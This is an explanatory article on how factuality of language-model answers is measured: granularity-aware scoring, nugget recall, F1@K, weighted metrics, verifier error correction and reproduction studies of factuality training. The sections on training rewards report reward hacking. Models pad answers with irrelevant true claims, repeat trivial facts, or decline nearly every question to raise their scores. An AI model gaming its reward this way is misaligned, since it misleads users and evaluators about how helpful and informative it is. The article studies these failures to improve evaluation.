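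Granularity is how precisely a sentence describes something, not how much information it contains. Adding "and set a new record" to "The skateboarder won the competition" provides more information, which a fact-checker would treat as a separate claim, but leaves "the skateboarder" just as coarse. Replacing "San Diego" with "California" makes an existing claim less precise.

Standard question sets usually give reference answers at only one level of detail, often the finest. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) cites earlier research in which differences in level of detail accounted for about 10–15% of the disagreements between word matching and human graders. The paper's alternative, GRANOLA QA, gives each question a list of correct answers, from finest to coarsest. If the question is where the Guildhall School of Music and Drama has its headquarters, the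 list could be the Barbican Centre, London and the UK.

The evaluator finds the finest level i that the model's answer matches and calculates two scores:

accuracy = 1 if the answer matches any level, otherwise 0

informativeness = e^(−λ(i − 1)) if the answer matches level i, otherwise 0

The setting λ controls how quickly informativeness falls as answers become less specific. If λ is 0.5, "the Barbican Centre" scores 1 for informativeness, "London" 0.61 and "the UK" 0.37, though all three get the full score for accuracy.

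To build a dataset of this kind, Yona and colleagues started with 12,452 questions about people, places and works. They looked up a short description of each answer in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had a language model write less specific versions of the answer, which gave an average of 2.9 answers per question. In a manual check of 124 questions, all the added answers were correct, but 6% of the cases had an answer that was too obvious to be useful. For example, "a music label" was accepted when the question asked which music label represents the singer Sarah Buxton. In 9% of the cases, the answers were not ordered from most to least specific, as when "a public university" came before "a public university in Utah".

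A single ranking of words by level of detail would not work, because the right order depends on the question. Ellinger and colleagues converted the levels in this dataset to a scale from 1 (finest) to 4 (coarsest) and found that "England", which appears 487 times, has different levels for different questions. They also used word count to decide which of two answers to the same question was finer, but this method gave the right answer only 51.5% of the time.

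Yona and colleagues also used the dataset to test a way of producing answers called DRAG (Decoding with Response Aggregation). It asks the model the same question several times, then uses a language model to find the most specific answer consistent with all the replies. If the replies have nothing useful in common, the method returns "I don't know". For example, ChatGPT's answers about the birth date of the economist Mark Bils included March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958, and the combined answer was "1958". Bils was born on December 1, 1958, so the combined answer is right even though all three full dates are wrong.

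When answers at several levels of detail counted as correct, DRAG raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and by more for obscure subjects. Ordinary decoding gained little from the more generous scoring because the models usually gave a detailed answer even when it was wrong. A single-level test therefore underestimates the models' knowledge. But the informativeness score matters because part of DRAG's gain comes from giving less detailed answers, which are easier to get right.

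Matching at each level still relies on word overlap, so the wrong date "March 22, 1958" gets an F1 of 50% against the correct coarse answer "1958", and a low matching threshold would accept it. A wrong answer also scores no lower than declining to answer, which can reward guessing. Suppose a model is certain of the year but has only a 40% chance of getting the full date right. If "1958" is the third level and λ is 0.5, answering with the year scores 0.37, while guessing the full date scores 0.40 on average.

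### Matching detail to confidence

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, changed this incentive by giving wrong answers a score of −1. Declining to answer scores 0, and a correct answer earns points for how much uncertainty it removes:

score of a correct answer = log(range before / range after) / log(range before / finest range)

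For dates, the starting range is 1,000 years and the finest level of detail is one day. An answer that gives the year narrows the range to one year, so it scores log(1,000) / log(365,000), or 0.54. A month scores 0.73, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. The model in the example would score 0.54 for giving the year but an average of −0.20 for guessing the full date. When the year is certain to be right, the model should give the full date only if it has at least a 77% chance of being right.

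Ellinger and Groh then trained four models to choose the level of detail themselves. They asked each model 20 times when and where well-known people were born and died, and looked for the most specific answer that at least 16 of the replies supported. If at least 16 replies agreed on the year but not the day, the model learned to answer with the year. If no answer had that much support, the model usually learned to say that it didn't know. The training also included a small number of questions from Yona and colleagues' dataset.

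The table shows the results for dates, with scores multiplied by 100. The "fixed limit" reduces every date from the original model to one level of detail, a century for LFM and a year for the others. Ellinger and Groh picked these levels after seeing which gave the best score.

| Model | Accuracy: original | Fixed limit | Trained | Score: original | Fixed limit | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
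| LFM (1.2 billion parameters) | 14% | 87% | 56% | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral (3 billion) | 38% | 75% | 70% | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen (9 billion) | 61% | 84% | 70% | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma (31 billion) | 50% | 83% | 63% | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

Accuracy is misleading when coarse answers count as correct. LFM was right 87% of the time by naming only the century, but this gave the reader almost no information. Training clearly beat the fixed limit for Ministral, and probably for Qwen, but Gemma, the largest model, did much better with the fixed limit. The results for places were also mixed. Without the penalty for errors, training lowered the score for places in all four models, so whether it helps there depends on how much a wrong answer harms the reader.

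Generic answers remain a problem. Ellinger and Groh compared four models with a template that gave answers such as "was written by an author" to questions about authors, spouses, owners and record labels. They assumed the template was always correct, and preferred a model's answer only if it was correct and more precise. The template won more often than it lost against every model, before and after training. An evaluator who accepts coarse answers should therefore exclude any that a person could give from the question alone.

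The same study shows how often a list of accepted answers can be incomplete. An annotator judged 136 answers to questions from Yona and colleagues' dataset, at first using only the reference answers. If these were insufficient or could be misleading, the annotator checked the web. Only 12 answers needed a web check, but it changed the labels of eight.

An LLM judge without web access agreed with the reference-only labels on 89.6% of a subset of 96 answers, and with the final labels on 92.7%. Ellinger and Groh suggest that the increase may be partly explained by valid coarser answers that were missing from the reference, which the judge accepted from its own knowledge and the web check confirmed. The difference is only three answers, but it shows how a good judge can appear to make mistakes when the reference is incomplete.

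People also find it hard to judge how detailed an answer is. Two annotators compared 200 pairs of answers and agreed on which was more detailed, or that neither was, in only 68% of cases. Most subjects other than dates and places have no natural levels of detail.

### Nuggets

Checking a long answer takes many such comparisons. Evaluators often write a list of nuggets, each a single piece of information that a good answer should contain, and count how many the answer covers. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the 2003 question-answering track of TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. Nugget coverage shows how much an answer leaves out, which factual precision does not measure.

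Some evaluators give partial credit. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 518 search requests, a judge labels each nugget "full" (1 point) if the answer contains it with its required conditions, "partial" (0.5) if the answer contains the main statement but lacks an important detail, and "none" (0) if the answer omits or contradicts it.

Here are three invented answers to a question about Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes:

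(A) "Curie won the 1903 physics prize jointly with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. Eight years later, the chemistry prize made her the first person with two Nobels."

(B) "In the early 1900s, Curie shared the physics prize. She received the 1911 chemistry prize for discovering two elements, radium and polonium."

(C) "Nobody before Curie had won two Nobel Prizes. The co-discoverer of radium received the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1910."

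| Nugget | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. | Full | Partial: no exact year | Partial: doesn't mention sharing |
| Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. | Full | Full | None: wrong year |
| Curie helped discover polonium and radium. | None | Full | Partial: only radium |
| Curie was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes. | Full | None | Full |
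| Coverage | 3/4 (75%) | 2.5/4 (63%) | 2/4 (50%) |

If only full matches counted, the scores would be 75%, 50% and 25%, so partial credit narrows the gap. Answer A never gives the year 1911, so the judge has to get it by adding eight years to 1903. Answer C gets the same mark for a wrong year as it would for leaving the prize out, so a separate measure of precision is needed to penalise the false date.

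Coverage scores depend heavily on which model is the judge. When three models judged the same unclarified searches in *Clarify-Then-Search*, the average scores were 19, 28 and 32 out of 100. The three search methods ranked in the same order under every judge, so the scores are better for comparing systems than for measuring how complete an answer is.

### Nuggets as questions and answers

A nugget written as a statement gives one answer in one wording. DoGMaTiQ, a program that generates nuggets automatically, instead writes each nugget as a question with one or more accepted answers. For example, one document may give the height of the Statue of Liberty as 305 feet and another as 93 meters. Written as statements, these look like two nuggets, and an answer that gives only one of them seems to miss a fact. DoGMaTiQ's format can combine them into one nugget, "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?",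 with both heights as accepted answers.

Each nugget also has a rule for combining its answers: "or" means any one of them is enough, as with the statue's height, and "and" means the text must give them all. The question "Which elements did Curie help discover?" would need "and", because naming only radium leaves out polonium.

To build a list of nuggets, which are question-and-answer pairs, DoGMaTiQ summarizes each relevant document and writes up to six nuggets from the summary. It merges questions that mean the same thing, removes answers that seem implausible or contradict the others, and keeps the 20 best nuggets. A small trained model chooses these using 19 criteria, such as clarity, relevance and how well the question suits the user's request.

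Li and colleagues tested the lists on 59 sets of reports submitted to a 2025 TREC task, covering 16 topics. They measured agreement between rankings of the systems with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. When the same automatic judge used DoGMaTiQ's lists and human-written lists, the two rankings had a tau of 0.73, so about 87% of the pairs of systems were in the same order. For lists from GINGER, which writes nuggets as statements, tau was 0.64.

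Agreement was lower when people both wrote the nuggets and judged the reports, with DoGMaTiQ's ranking reaching a tau of 0.51 against theirs. But an automatic judge using the human-written nuggets reached only 0.58, so much of the remaining disagreement seems to come from matching nuggets to reports rather than from the choice of nuggets.

### Matching in stages

*LongRecall* breaks the matching into smaller steps. Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, define recall as

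recall = reference facts that the answer covers / all reference facts

A reference fact counts as covered if one fact from the answer, or several together, entail it. Checking every possible combination would take far too long, so the system narrows the choice first:

1. It splits the answer into facts of about the same size as those in the reference, and replaces pronouns with names.
2. For each reference fact, it selects the facts from the answer with the most similar wording, allowing for small differences in spelling.
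3. A language model checks whether any of these entail the reference fact, alone or together. If so, the fact is covered and the search stops.
4. Otherwise, the system selects facts with a similar meaning, skips those it has already rejected, and checks again.
5. If it still finds no match, the fact is not covered.

One example is a question about influential European film directors. The reference lists Federico Fellini and his film *8½*. The answer writes the title as "Eight and a Half" and calls the director "Il Maestro", so a search for Fellini's name fails, but the fourth step can still find the match. The reference also lists Jean-Luc Godard, who appears in the answer only as an inspiration for another director. A name search would count this as a match, but the entailment check should reject it.

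Ardestani and colleagues compared this approach with word matching and with a single prompt that gives a judge both complete lists. The table shows how well each method identified correct matches in 900 sampled cases, measured by F1 score, where 1 is perfect. QAMPARI and RoMQA contain questions with lists of answers, and ExpertQA contains explanations by specialists.

| Method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
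|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Single prompt, Gemini | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| LongRecall, Gemini | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall, Qwen | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Word matching works fairly well for lists because names often appear unchanged, but it is almost useless for explanations. With the single prompt, the judge often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to something in the answer. LongRecall avoids much of this error by showing the judge only a few candidates at a time, though explanations remain difficult.

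The labels for this comparison came from another language model, Llama 3.3 70B. Its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on 80 pairs of facts from each of two datasets (kappas of 0.87 and 0.82). The comparison may therefore favor a system that judges matches the way the researchers do.

The two versions of LongRecall also made different kinds of mistakes. In 50 difficult cases from each dataset, Gemini wrongly accepted 28%, often when the answer was too general, such as when it lacked a year that the reference required. Qwen wrongly accepted 6% to 14% but wrongly rejected 8% to 16%, compared with 2% to 10% for Gemini, including some valid paraphrases and technical terms. A test set needs both paraphrases and vague answers, because paraphrases alone would favor Gemini and vague answers alone would favor Qwen.

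People don't always apply strict entailment either. One answer gave the correct location of the town of Pittston but left out Luzerne County, which was in the reference. The human annotators accepted the answer, while the language models rejected it. Either decision can be reasonable, depending on whether the county matters to the question. Evaluators should mark the essential details in each reference fact in advance, so that this isn't left to the judge.

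### Good facts missing from the list

Scoring against a reference list can penalize a good answer that the list's authors did not foresee. For example, an answer about Curie's prizes might explain that the original nomination for the 1903 prize left her out. That is true and relevant, but none of the four nuggets above covers it. The fact doesn't lower factual precision if the evaluator checks it against outside evidence, but in an answer of limited length it takes up space that could have gone to a fact on the list.

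Two careful authors can easily write different nugget lists. Li and colleagues paired ten human-written nuggets about the Murchison meteorite with the closest nuggets from DoGMaTiQ. Only two pairs covered the same information, though most of the others covered related aspects of the meteorite. They also found that scores for individual topics varied widely even when the overall rankings agreed. A nugget list is therefore much better for comparing systems across many questions than for grading a single answer.

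One reply to the objection is to collect facts from several sources. *Clarify-Then-Search* builds each list from a single run of one search agent, so an answer gets no credit for a fact the agent missed. FactRBench, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues released with VERIFACT, draws on more sources. Of its 1,096 prompts, 649 come from FactBench's collection of real user requests. Four language models each answered these 649 prompts, and VERIFACT extracted the claims and kept those that search results supported. The combined lists average about 71 facts per prompt.

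The other 447 prompts are questions from Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics. Their lists average about 64 facts, taken from about three human answers per question. Liu and colleagues required each question to have at least two answers of 70 words or more, each with over 35 upvotes. They also removed prompts with too many legitimate answers, such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo, because no list could cover them all.

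Pooling makes it less likely that a good fact is missing, but it has disadvantages. A longer list makes a concise answer look incomplete. Twenty well-chosen facts would cover only 28% of a list of 71, unless the score gives more weight to important facts. Models that help write the list may also have an advantage. Llama 3.1 405B contributed facts to FactRBench and was also tested on it, so it was scored partly against its own facts. The list also still lacks any fact that all four models omitted or that the search failed to confirm.

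Li and colleagues saw a related problem when they used a Llama model to generate nuggets. Ten of the tested systems had used Llama to plan their reports around their own nuggets, and these systems received inflated scores. The tau between the resulting ranking and the one from human-written nuggets fell from 0.73 to 0.32. Generating the reference nuggets with a different model family avoided most of the problem, as did taking nuggets from documents instead of from the answers being tested.

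The other option is to revise the list after seeing real answers, as Lelièvre and colleagues did with their answer key. For long answers, an evaluator can collect the supported claims that match no nugget and have a person decide which ones a good answer should include. These claims should come from all the systems tested, since adding only one system's facts would favor that system. After each revision, the evaluator has to rescore every answer and publish the new list, because scores on the old and new lists may not be comparable.

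## Combining verdicts into a score

Once the verifier has judged every claim, the evaluator turns the verdicts into a number. If T is the number of claims extracted from an answer and S is the number that the evidence supports, factual precision is

P = S / T

Precision takes no account of omissions. A list of nuggets could reveal them, but as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) points out, it is usually impossible to list every fact that an ideal long answer should contain. SAFE's developers replaced the list with a number, K, which stands for how many supported facts a user wants:

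R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

Suppose an answer about Marie Curie makes 20 claims and the evidence supports 11. Precision is 11/20, or 0.55. If K is 20, recall is also 0.55, and so is F1@K. If K is 10, the same answer has more than enough supported claims, so recall is 1 and F1@K rises to 2 × 0.55 / 1.55, or 0.71.

### Why long answers score higher

Song and colleagues, who use F1@K in VERISCORE, acknowledge that it favors longer answers. A little algebra shows how strongly. As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to

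F1@K = 2S / (T + K)

An extra claim then raises the score, on average, if its chance of being supported is more than S / (T + K), which is half the current score. For the Curie answer at K = 20, that threshold is only 27.5%. If the model adds ten more claims and the evidence supports four, precision falls from 0.55 to 0.50 but F1@K rises from 0.55 to 0.60. The incentive to add uncertain claims disappears once an answer has K supported claims, because recall can't go higher.

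Short answers score lower for the same reason. An answer with five claims, all supported, scores 0.40 at K = 20. Song and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5. The one averaging about 16 sentences per answer scored 56.0 out of 100, while the one averaging about 9 scored 43.5, which they attribute to lower recall. They call it debatable whether longer answers are better, since the later facts in a long answer tend to be less accurate.

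### Where K comes from

Song and colleagues set K separately for each type of prompt, as the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compared. It ranged from 11 for general chatbot requests to 32 for LongFact. These are plausible lengths, but a model's score then depends on which other models are in the comparison. In this invented example, the choice of K decides which model wins:

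| | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@10 | F1@30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Model B | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Amatya and colleagues measured the effect on real answers by scoring the same biographies with the K values from five different pools of models. Their untrained model scored 0.44 at K = 5 and 0.33 at K = 29. The lowest K came from a pool that included five versions of a model that answers in a few words. The six models compared ranked in the same order at every K, but the shift of 0.11 was larger than any gap between the models that wrote full answers. F1@K scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if K is the same.

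*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025) calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately. This avoids having to choose K, but readers must weigh the two measures themselves. Some tasks have a natural K. If a user provides 15 facts and asks for a text that includes them all, K is 15. For other tasks, an evaluator can choose K before seeing any answers, based on how much detail the prompt calls for, and also report the score at a smaller and a larger K.

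The score also depends on how the evaluator averages the results. In Amatya and colleagues' test, the untrained model's biographies contained 27.6 claims on average, of which 12.0 were supported. Pooling all the claims gives a precision of 43%. The published figure is 35% because it averages the precision of each biography, which gives a short, poor biography as much weight as a long, accurate one.

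### When the main answer is wrong

Precision and F1@K give every claim the same weight, so an answer can score well even if it gets the user's question wrong. If someone asks how many planets the solar system has, an answer that wrongly says nine but adds twenty correct details about the planets has a precision of 95%.

The planet question appears in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025), which also introduces VitalErrors, a test set of 6,733 queries. About 3,000 queries have a single answer, and the rest are open-ended, such as requests for a biography. GPT-4o answered each query in a paragraph and then produced two altered versions, one that omitted the most important piece of information and one that changed it. For example, GPT-4o correctly wrote that Geronimo belonged to the Apache tribe, then changed the tribe to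 Sioux in the altered version.

The VITAL metric uses a language model to label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the query, regardless of whether the claim is true. It then calculates precision on only the vital claims. It also checks whether the answer contains any unsupported vital claims and how many vital nuggets the answer covers. The table shows results for the single-answer queries.

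| Measure | Original reply | Main answer missing | Main answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision on vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Replies with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Vital nuggets covered | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

When the main answer was wrong, FActScore fell by only six points, about as much as one or two errors among 22 claims should lower it, while precision on the vital claims fell by 24 points. Neither measure of precision detected a missing main answer, since an omitted claim can't be wrong, but coverage of the vital nuggets fell by almost half.

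The gains were much smaller for open-ended queries. When the key fact was wrong, precision on vital claims fell by 7 points, while FActScore fell by 5. A biography has no single main answer, and the model labeled about 11 claims in each reply as vital, so one error had little effect on the score.

Two features of the test limit what it shows about real answers. GPT-4o both chose which fact to alter and labeled which claims were vital, so the test probably favors the metric. Also, 45% of the unaltered replies had an unsupported vital claim. Some of these must be real errors by GPT-4o, but others may be verifier mistakes or gaps in the reference documents. The metric is especially sensitive to such mistakes and gaps because a single verdict of "unsupported" can trigger it.

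### Choosing the weights

Instead of dropping the less important claims, an evaluator can keep them all and give each a weight w:

weighted precision = (sum of w for the supported claims) / (sum of w for all claims)

Suppose an answer has a wrong main claim and nine correct details. With equal weights it scores 90%. If the main claim counts five times as much as a detail, the score drops to 9/14, or 64%. If it counts ten times as much, the score drops to 9/19, or 47%. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues do not settle how to choose these weights, but suggest they may depend on the topic and on what users want.

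In medicine, claims can be weighted by the harm an error could do. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VetScore*, check claims in answers to veterinary questions against the passages that each answer quotes. A language model rates each claim from 1 (no clinical consequence if wrong) to 5 (direct harm to the patient), and the claim's weight is this rating raised to the power of 2.426. They chose the exponent so that claims rated 5 carry half the total weight if all five ratings are equally common. An unsupported claim about a drug dose can then lower the score about 50 times as much as one about the year of a study.

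Veterinary students and practitioners rated 4,068 claims for comparison. They agreed less about harm than about whether the passage supported the claim (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47 and 0.62). With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, the scores for each answer had a correlation of 0.80 with the experts' weighted scores when the weights were used and 0.81 when they were left out. The weights helped only when Kartáč and colleagues measured the total amount of unsupported harm in a passage rather than its share. In that case, they raised the correlation from 0.68 to 0.75. The total is also more useful than the share for warning a vet about a dangerous passage.

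### Weighting what is missing

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, apply weights to recall. They object to taking K from the behavior of the models under test, because the right number of facts depends on the question and the level of detail it asks for. Their system retrieves documents about the query, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the query and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The system rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, usually with equal weight, to get the fact's importance:

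weighted recall = (total importance of the facts the answer covers) / (total importance of all the facts)

Suppose the question is which Nobel Prizes Curie won, and the system finds four facts. The two prizes are rated highest, with an importance of 2 each. The names of the people who shared the first prize have an importance of 1, and Curie's birth in Warsaw has 0.25. An answer that gives only the two prizes covers half the facts but has a weighted recall of 4/5.25, or 76%.

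Jafari and colleagues tested six models on 183 biographies and 400 other prompts. Unweighted recall was 3% to 11% for biographies and 30% to 44% for LongFact. The models covered the few most important facts better than the full set. This suggests that unweighted recall exaggerates how much a reader would miss, though any answer of limited length would show the same pattern to some extent.

The absolute figures may be unreliable. Precision on biographies was at most 14%, far below what other studies find, and most of the claims were neither supported nor contradicted. The retrieved documents probably covered too little of each person's life, which would also distort recall. The relevance and salience ratings may overlap, because the prompt defines salience as importance "for answering the query". Jafari and colleagues did not compare the ratings with human judgments.

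### Retesting five training methods

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the most thorough test so far of how much these choices affect results. They tried to reproduce five methods for training models to be more factual, first in each method's original setup. None reproduced in full:

- FLAME trains on pairs of answers ranked by factual precision. Its gain on biographies was 2.6 points, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. The original also reported no loss of helpfulness, with the model winning 51% of comparisons against a conventionally trained one, but the retrained model won only 38%.
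- FactAlign learns from labels on whole answers and on single sentences. The released model beat its starting point by 2.7 points in F1@100. A version that Amatya and colleagues trained themselves, without part of the original data mixture, lost 2.6 points.
- KnowRL rewards correct short answers and gives some credit for declining. The released model's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, at least as large a gain as the original paper reported.
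- FactGRPO, the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, rewards supported claims. Precision on biographies rose by 1 point, compared with 21 in the original paper.
- FAITH tells the model how well it seems to know the answer. Precision rose by 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 for the equivalent version in the original paper.

KnowRL's gain is misleading because its accuracy counts only the questions the model tries to answer. The share of questions the model declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500.

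Amatya and colleagues then used each of the five methods to train the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They tested the trained models on two sets of short questions, one with about 500 requests for biographies and the other with about 250 requests for other facts. The table shows the biography results, with precision before and after a language model filtered out claims that were irrelevant to the prompt.

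| Model | Claims per answer | Supported | Precision | Precision after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH had the highest precision because its biographies averaged only three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. F1@K also accounts for recall, which was only 2% for FAITH. Among the models that wrote full answers, only FactGRPO gained significantly. Its F1@K after filtering was 0.017 above the untrained model's, but this gain was no longer significant when K rose from 20 to 23.

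The study doesn't prove that the original gains were false. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, on one small model, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They ran FactGRPO for only about a tenth of its original training steps. The study gives stronger evidence about the metrics, because it compared them on the same answers.

Claim extraction was one source of noise. Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, and the two runs extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers. In a separate check with SAFE, repeating the evaluation of one model on 64 prompts changed its F1@100 by 1.5 points. This change is more than half of FactAlign's gain, so an evaluator who runs the extraction once could easily mistake noise for an improvement in the model.

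The source of evidence had a much larger effect. Switching from web search to the subject's Wikipedia article cut precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking. FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model with web search but significantly above it with Wikipedia, so a developer could report either a gain or no gain from the same answers.

Filtering out irrelevant claims cut precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on the other requests. General statements are easy to support, so they had been raising the average. The filter also moved the untrained model from first to fourth among the models with full answers. These drops are upper limits because the filter also removed many relevant claims. In a human audit, 99% of the claims it kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant.

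### What the verifier's errors do to the score

VERISCORE's errors in the same audit, where it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, do more than lower the scores. They also shrink the differences between models. Out of every 100 claims in those biographies, VERISCORE accepts 35, of which 34 are really supported. It rejects 65, of which about 23 should have passed. So the evidence supports 57 claims and VERISCORE recognizes 34 of them, or 60%. It correctly rejects about 98% of the others. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relationship. If θ is the true share of supported claims, a is the share of these that the judge accepts, and b is the share of the others that it rejects, then

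published score = a × θ + (1 − b) × (1 − θ)

With a = 0.60 and b = 0.98, this is about 0.02 + 0.58θ. A model whose claims were all supported would score only 60%, and a true improvement of 10 points would appear as about 6, so a study could miss a real gain.

Solving for θ gives a correction that dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening:

θ = (published score + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

The evaluator needs human labels to estimate a and b. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for one fairly typical judge, about 200 labels would narrow the corrected score to a range of 10 points. A factuality evaluation would probably need more, because claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. Dividing by a + b − 1, here 0.58, also multiplies sampling error by about 1.7.

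A larger risk is assuming that the verifier has the same error rates on every model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade two small models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge had an a + b − 1 of 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, which is close to guessing. Applying one model's error rates to both can reverse a comparison, and in one of Fiedler's tests the better model appeared clearly worse. Long answers carry a similar risk because statements of dates and jobs are easier to verify than claims about causes. The human labels should therefore include claims from every model in the comparison.

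The correction can't make up for missing evidence, because Amatya and colleagues' annotators judged only the search results and passages in front of them.

### Using the score as a training reward

A flaw that slightly distorts a comparison can do more damage in training, because the model learns to exploit it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained a Llama model with this reward:

reward = S / (1 + T) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

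The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count.

The first term rewards any true claim, whether or not it answers the question. Suppose a model makes eight claims about a little-known engineer and the evidence supports four, which gives a term of 4/9, or 0.44. If the model adds ten true statements about engineering in general, the term rises to 14/19, or 0.74. In the published setup μ is 0.1, so the relevance term can lower the score by at most 0.1, about a third of that gain. The 1 added to the denominator also slightly favors longer answers. An answer with one claim, which is supported, scores 0.50 on this term, while one with twenty supported claims scores 0.95.

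Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments. Asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. They then compared versions of the reward across six sets of prompts. The last column shows how often a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

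| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The second version had the best precision and more supported claims than most of the others, so it would score very well on F1@K, but its answers were the least helpful. Adding the relevance term lowered precision by a few points and made the answers better than the original model's. When the reward for detail was ten times as large, the problem came back despite the relevance term.

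Amatya and colleagues found similar answers in their own training run without the relevance term. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 for precision. With the relevance term restored, the reward still rose with the number of irrelevant claims. However, 36% of this model's biographies contained such claims, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for models that wrote full answers. So although the reward encourages irrelevant claims, their short run does not show that training produced more of them.

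Repeating a true claim can also raise the score. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography that gets perfect precision by stating ten times that Joe Biden is a human. To prevent this, *Core* counts only claims that are informative and different from one another.

Rewards can also lead a model to say too little. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models learned to avoid errors by giving brief, uninformative answers. The researchers first tried rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's. This barely increased the number of claims, possibly because the judge marked down the original model's longer answers for their many errors. They also tried a reward based on the number of claims relative to the original answer, which directly penalizes lost detail.

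Under KnowRL's reward, declining can become the best strategy. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and declining earns 1. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, on average, so it beats declining only if p is above two-thirds. On SimpleQA, these small models are rarely right, so declining almost always earns more. In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model ended up declining at least 97% of the time. A run that followed the paper's full recipe avoided this, which they attribute to its preliminary training stage and lower learning rate.

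### What to report

A reader can interpret a factuality score only if the report gives these details alongside it:

- **Claim counts.** Give the average number of extracted and supported claims per answer, and the share that are irrelevant or repeated.
- **Abstentions.** Give the share of prompts that the model declined, and say how answers without claims count. FAITH's precision on the general requests was 10% when such answers scored zero and 78% when Amatya and colleagues left them out.
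- **K.** State its value, how it was chosen and whether it was fixed before the comparison.
- **Evidence source.** Name the search engine or collection and the date, and say whether the verifier read snippets or full pages.
- **Judge.** Name the exact models that extracted and verified the claims, with their error rates on human-labeled claims from each model tested. When Amatya and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with an open model as the judge of short answers, up to a third of the labels on one question set changed.
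- **Unsettled claims.** State the rule for counting them, and give the share of claims with each verdict.

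## Checking the human labels behind the evaluation

Most of the error rates given so far come from comparing a verifier's verdicts with human labels, but the people who write those labels face the same difficulties as the verifier. Song and colleagues examined nine claims on which their annotators had disagreed and found four causes. Sometimes an annotator made a slip, such as misreading a name. Sometimes two annotators understood the wording differently, for example when the claim used "can" and the evidence used "could". Some claims were long and hard to check. For others, the evidence gave only indirect support, and one annotator missed the connection.

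Wrong labels can make the better verifier look worse. If 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect verifier scores 90%, while one that repeats all the annotators' mistakes can score 100%.

### Using models to find doubtful labels

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for bad labels in 14 fact-checking datasets. In each example, the verifier has to decide whether a document supports a statement. They first had a language model discard statements that couldn't be checked on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." They also removed statements that nearly copied the document, and then balanced the number of supported and unsupported examples, which left 1,749 examples in total.

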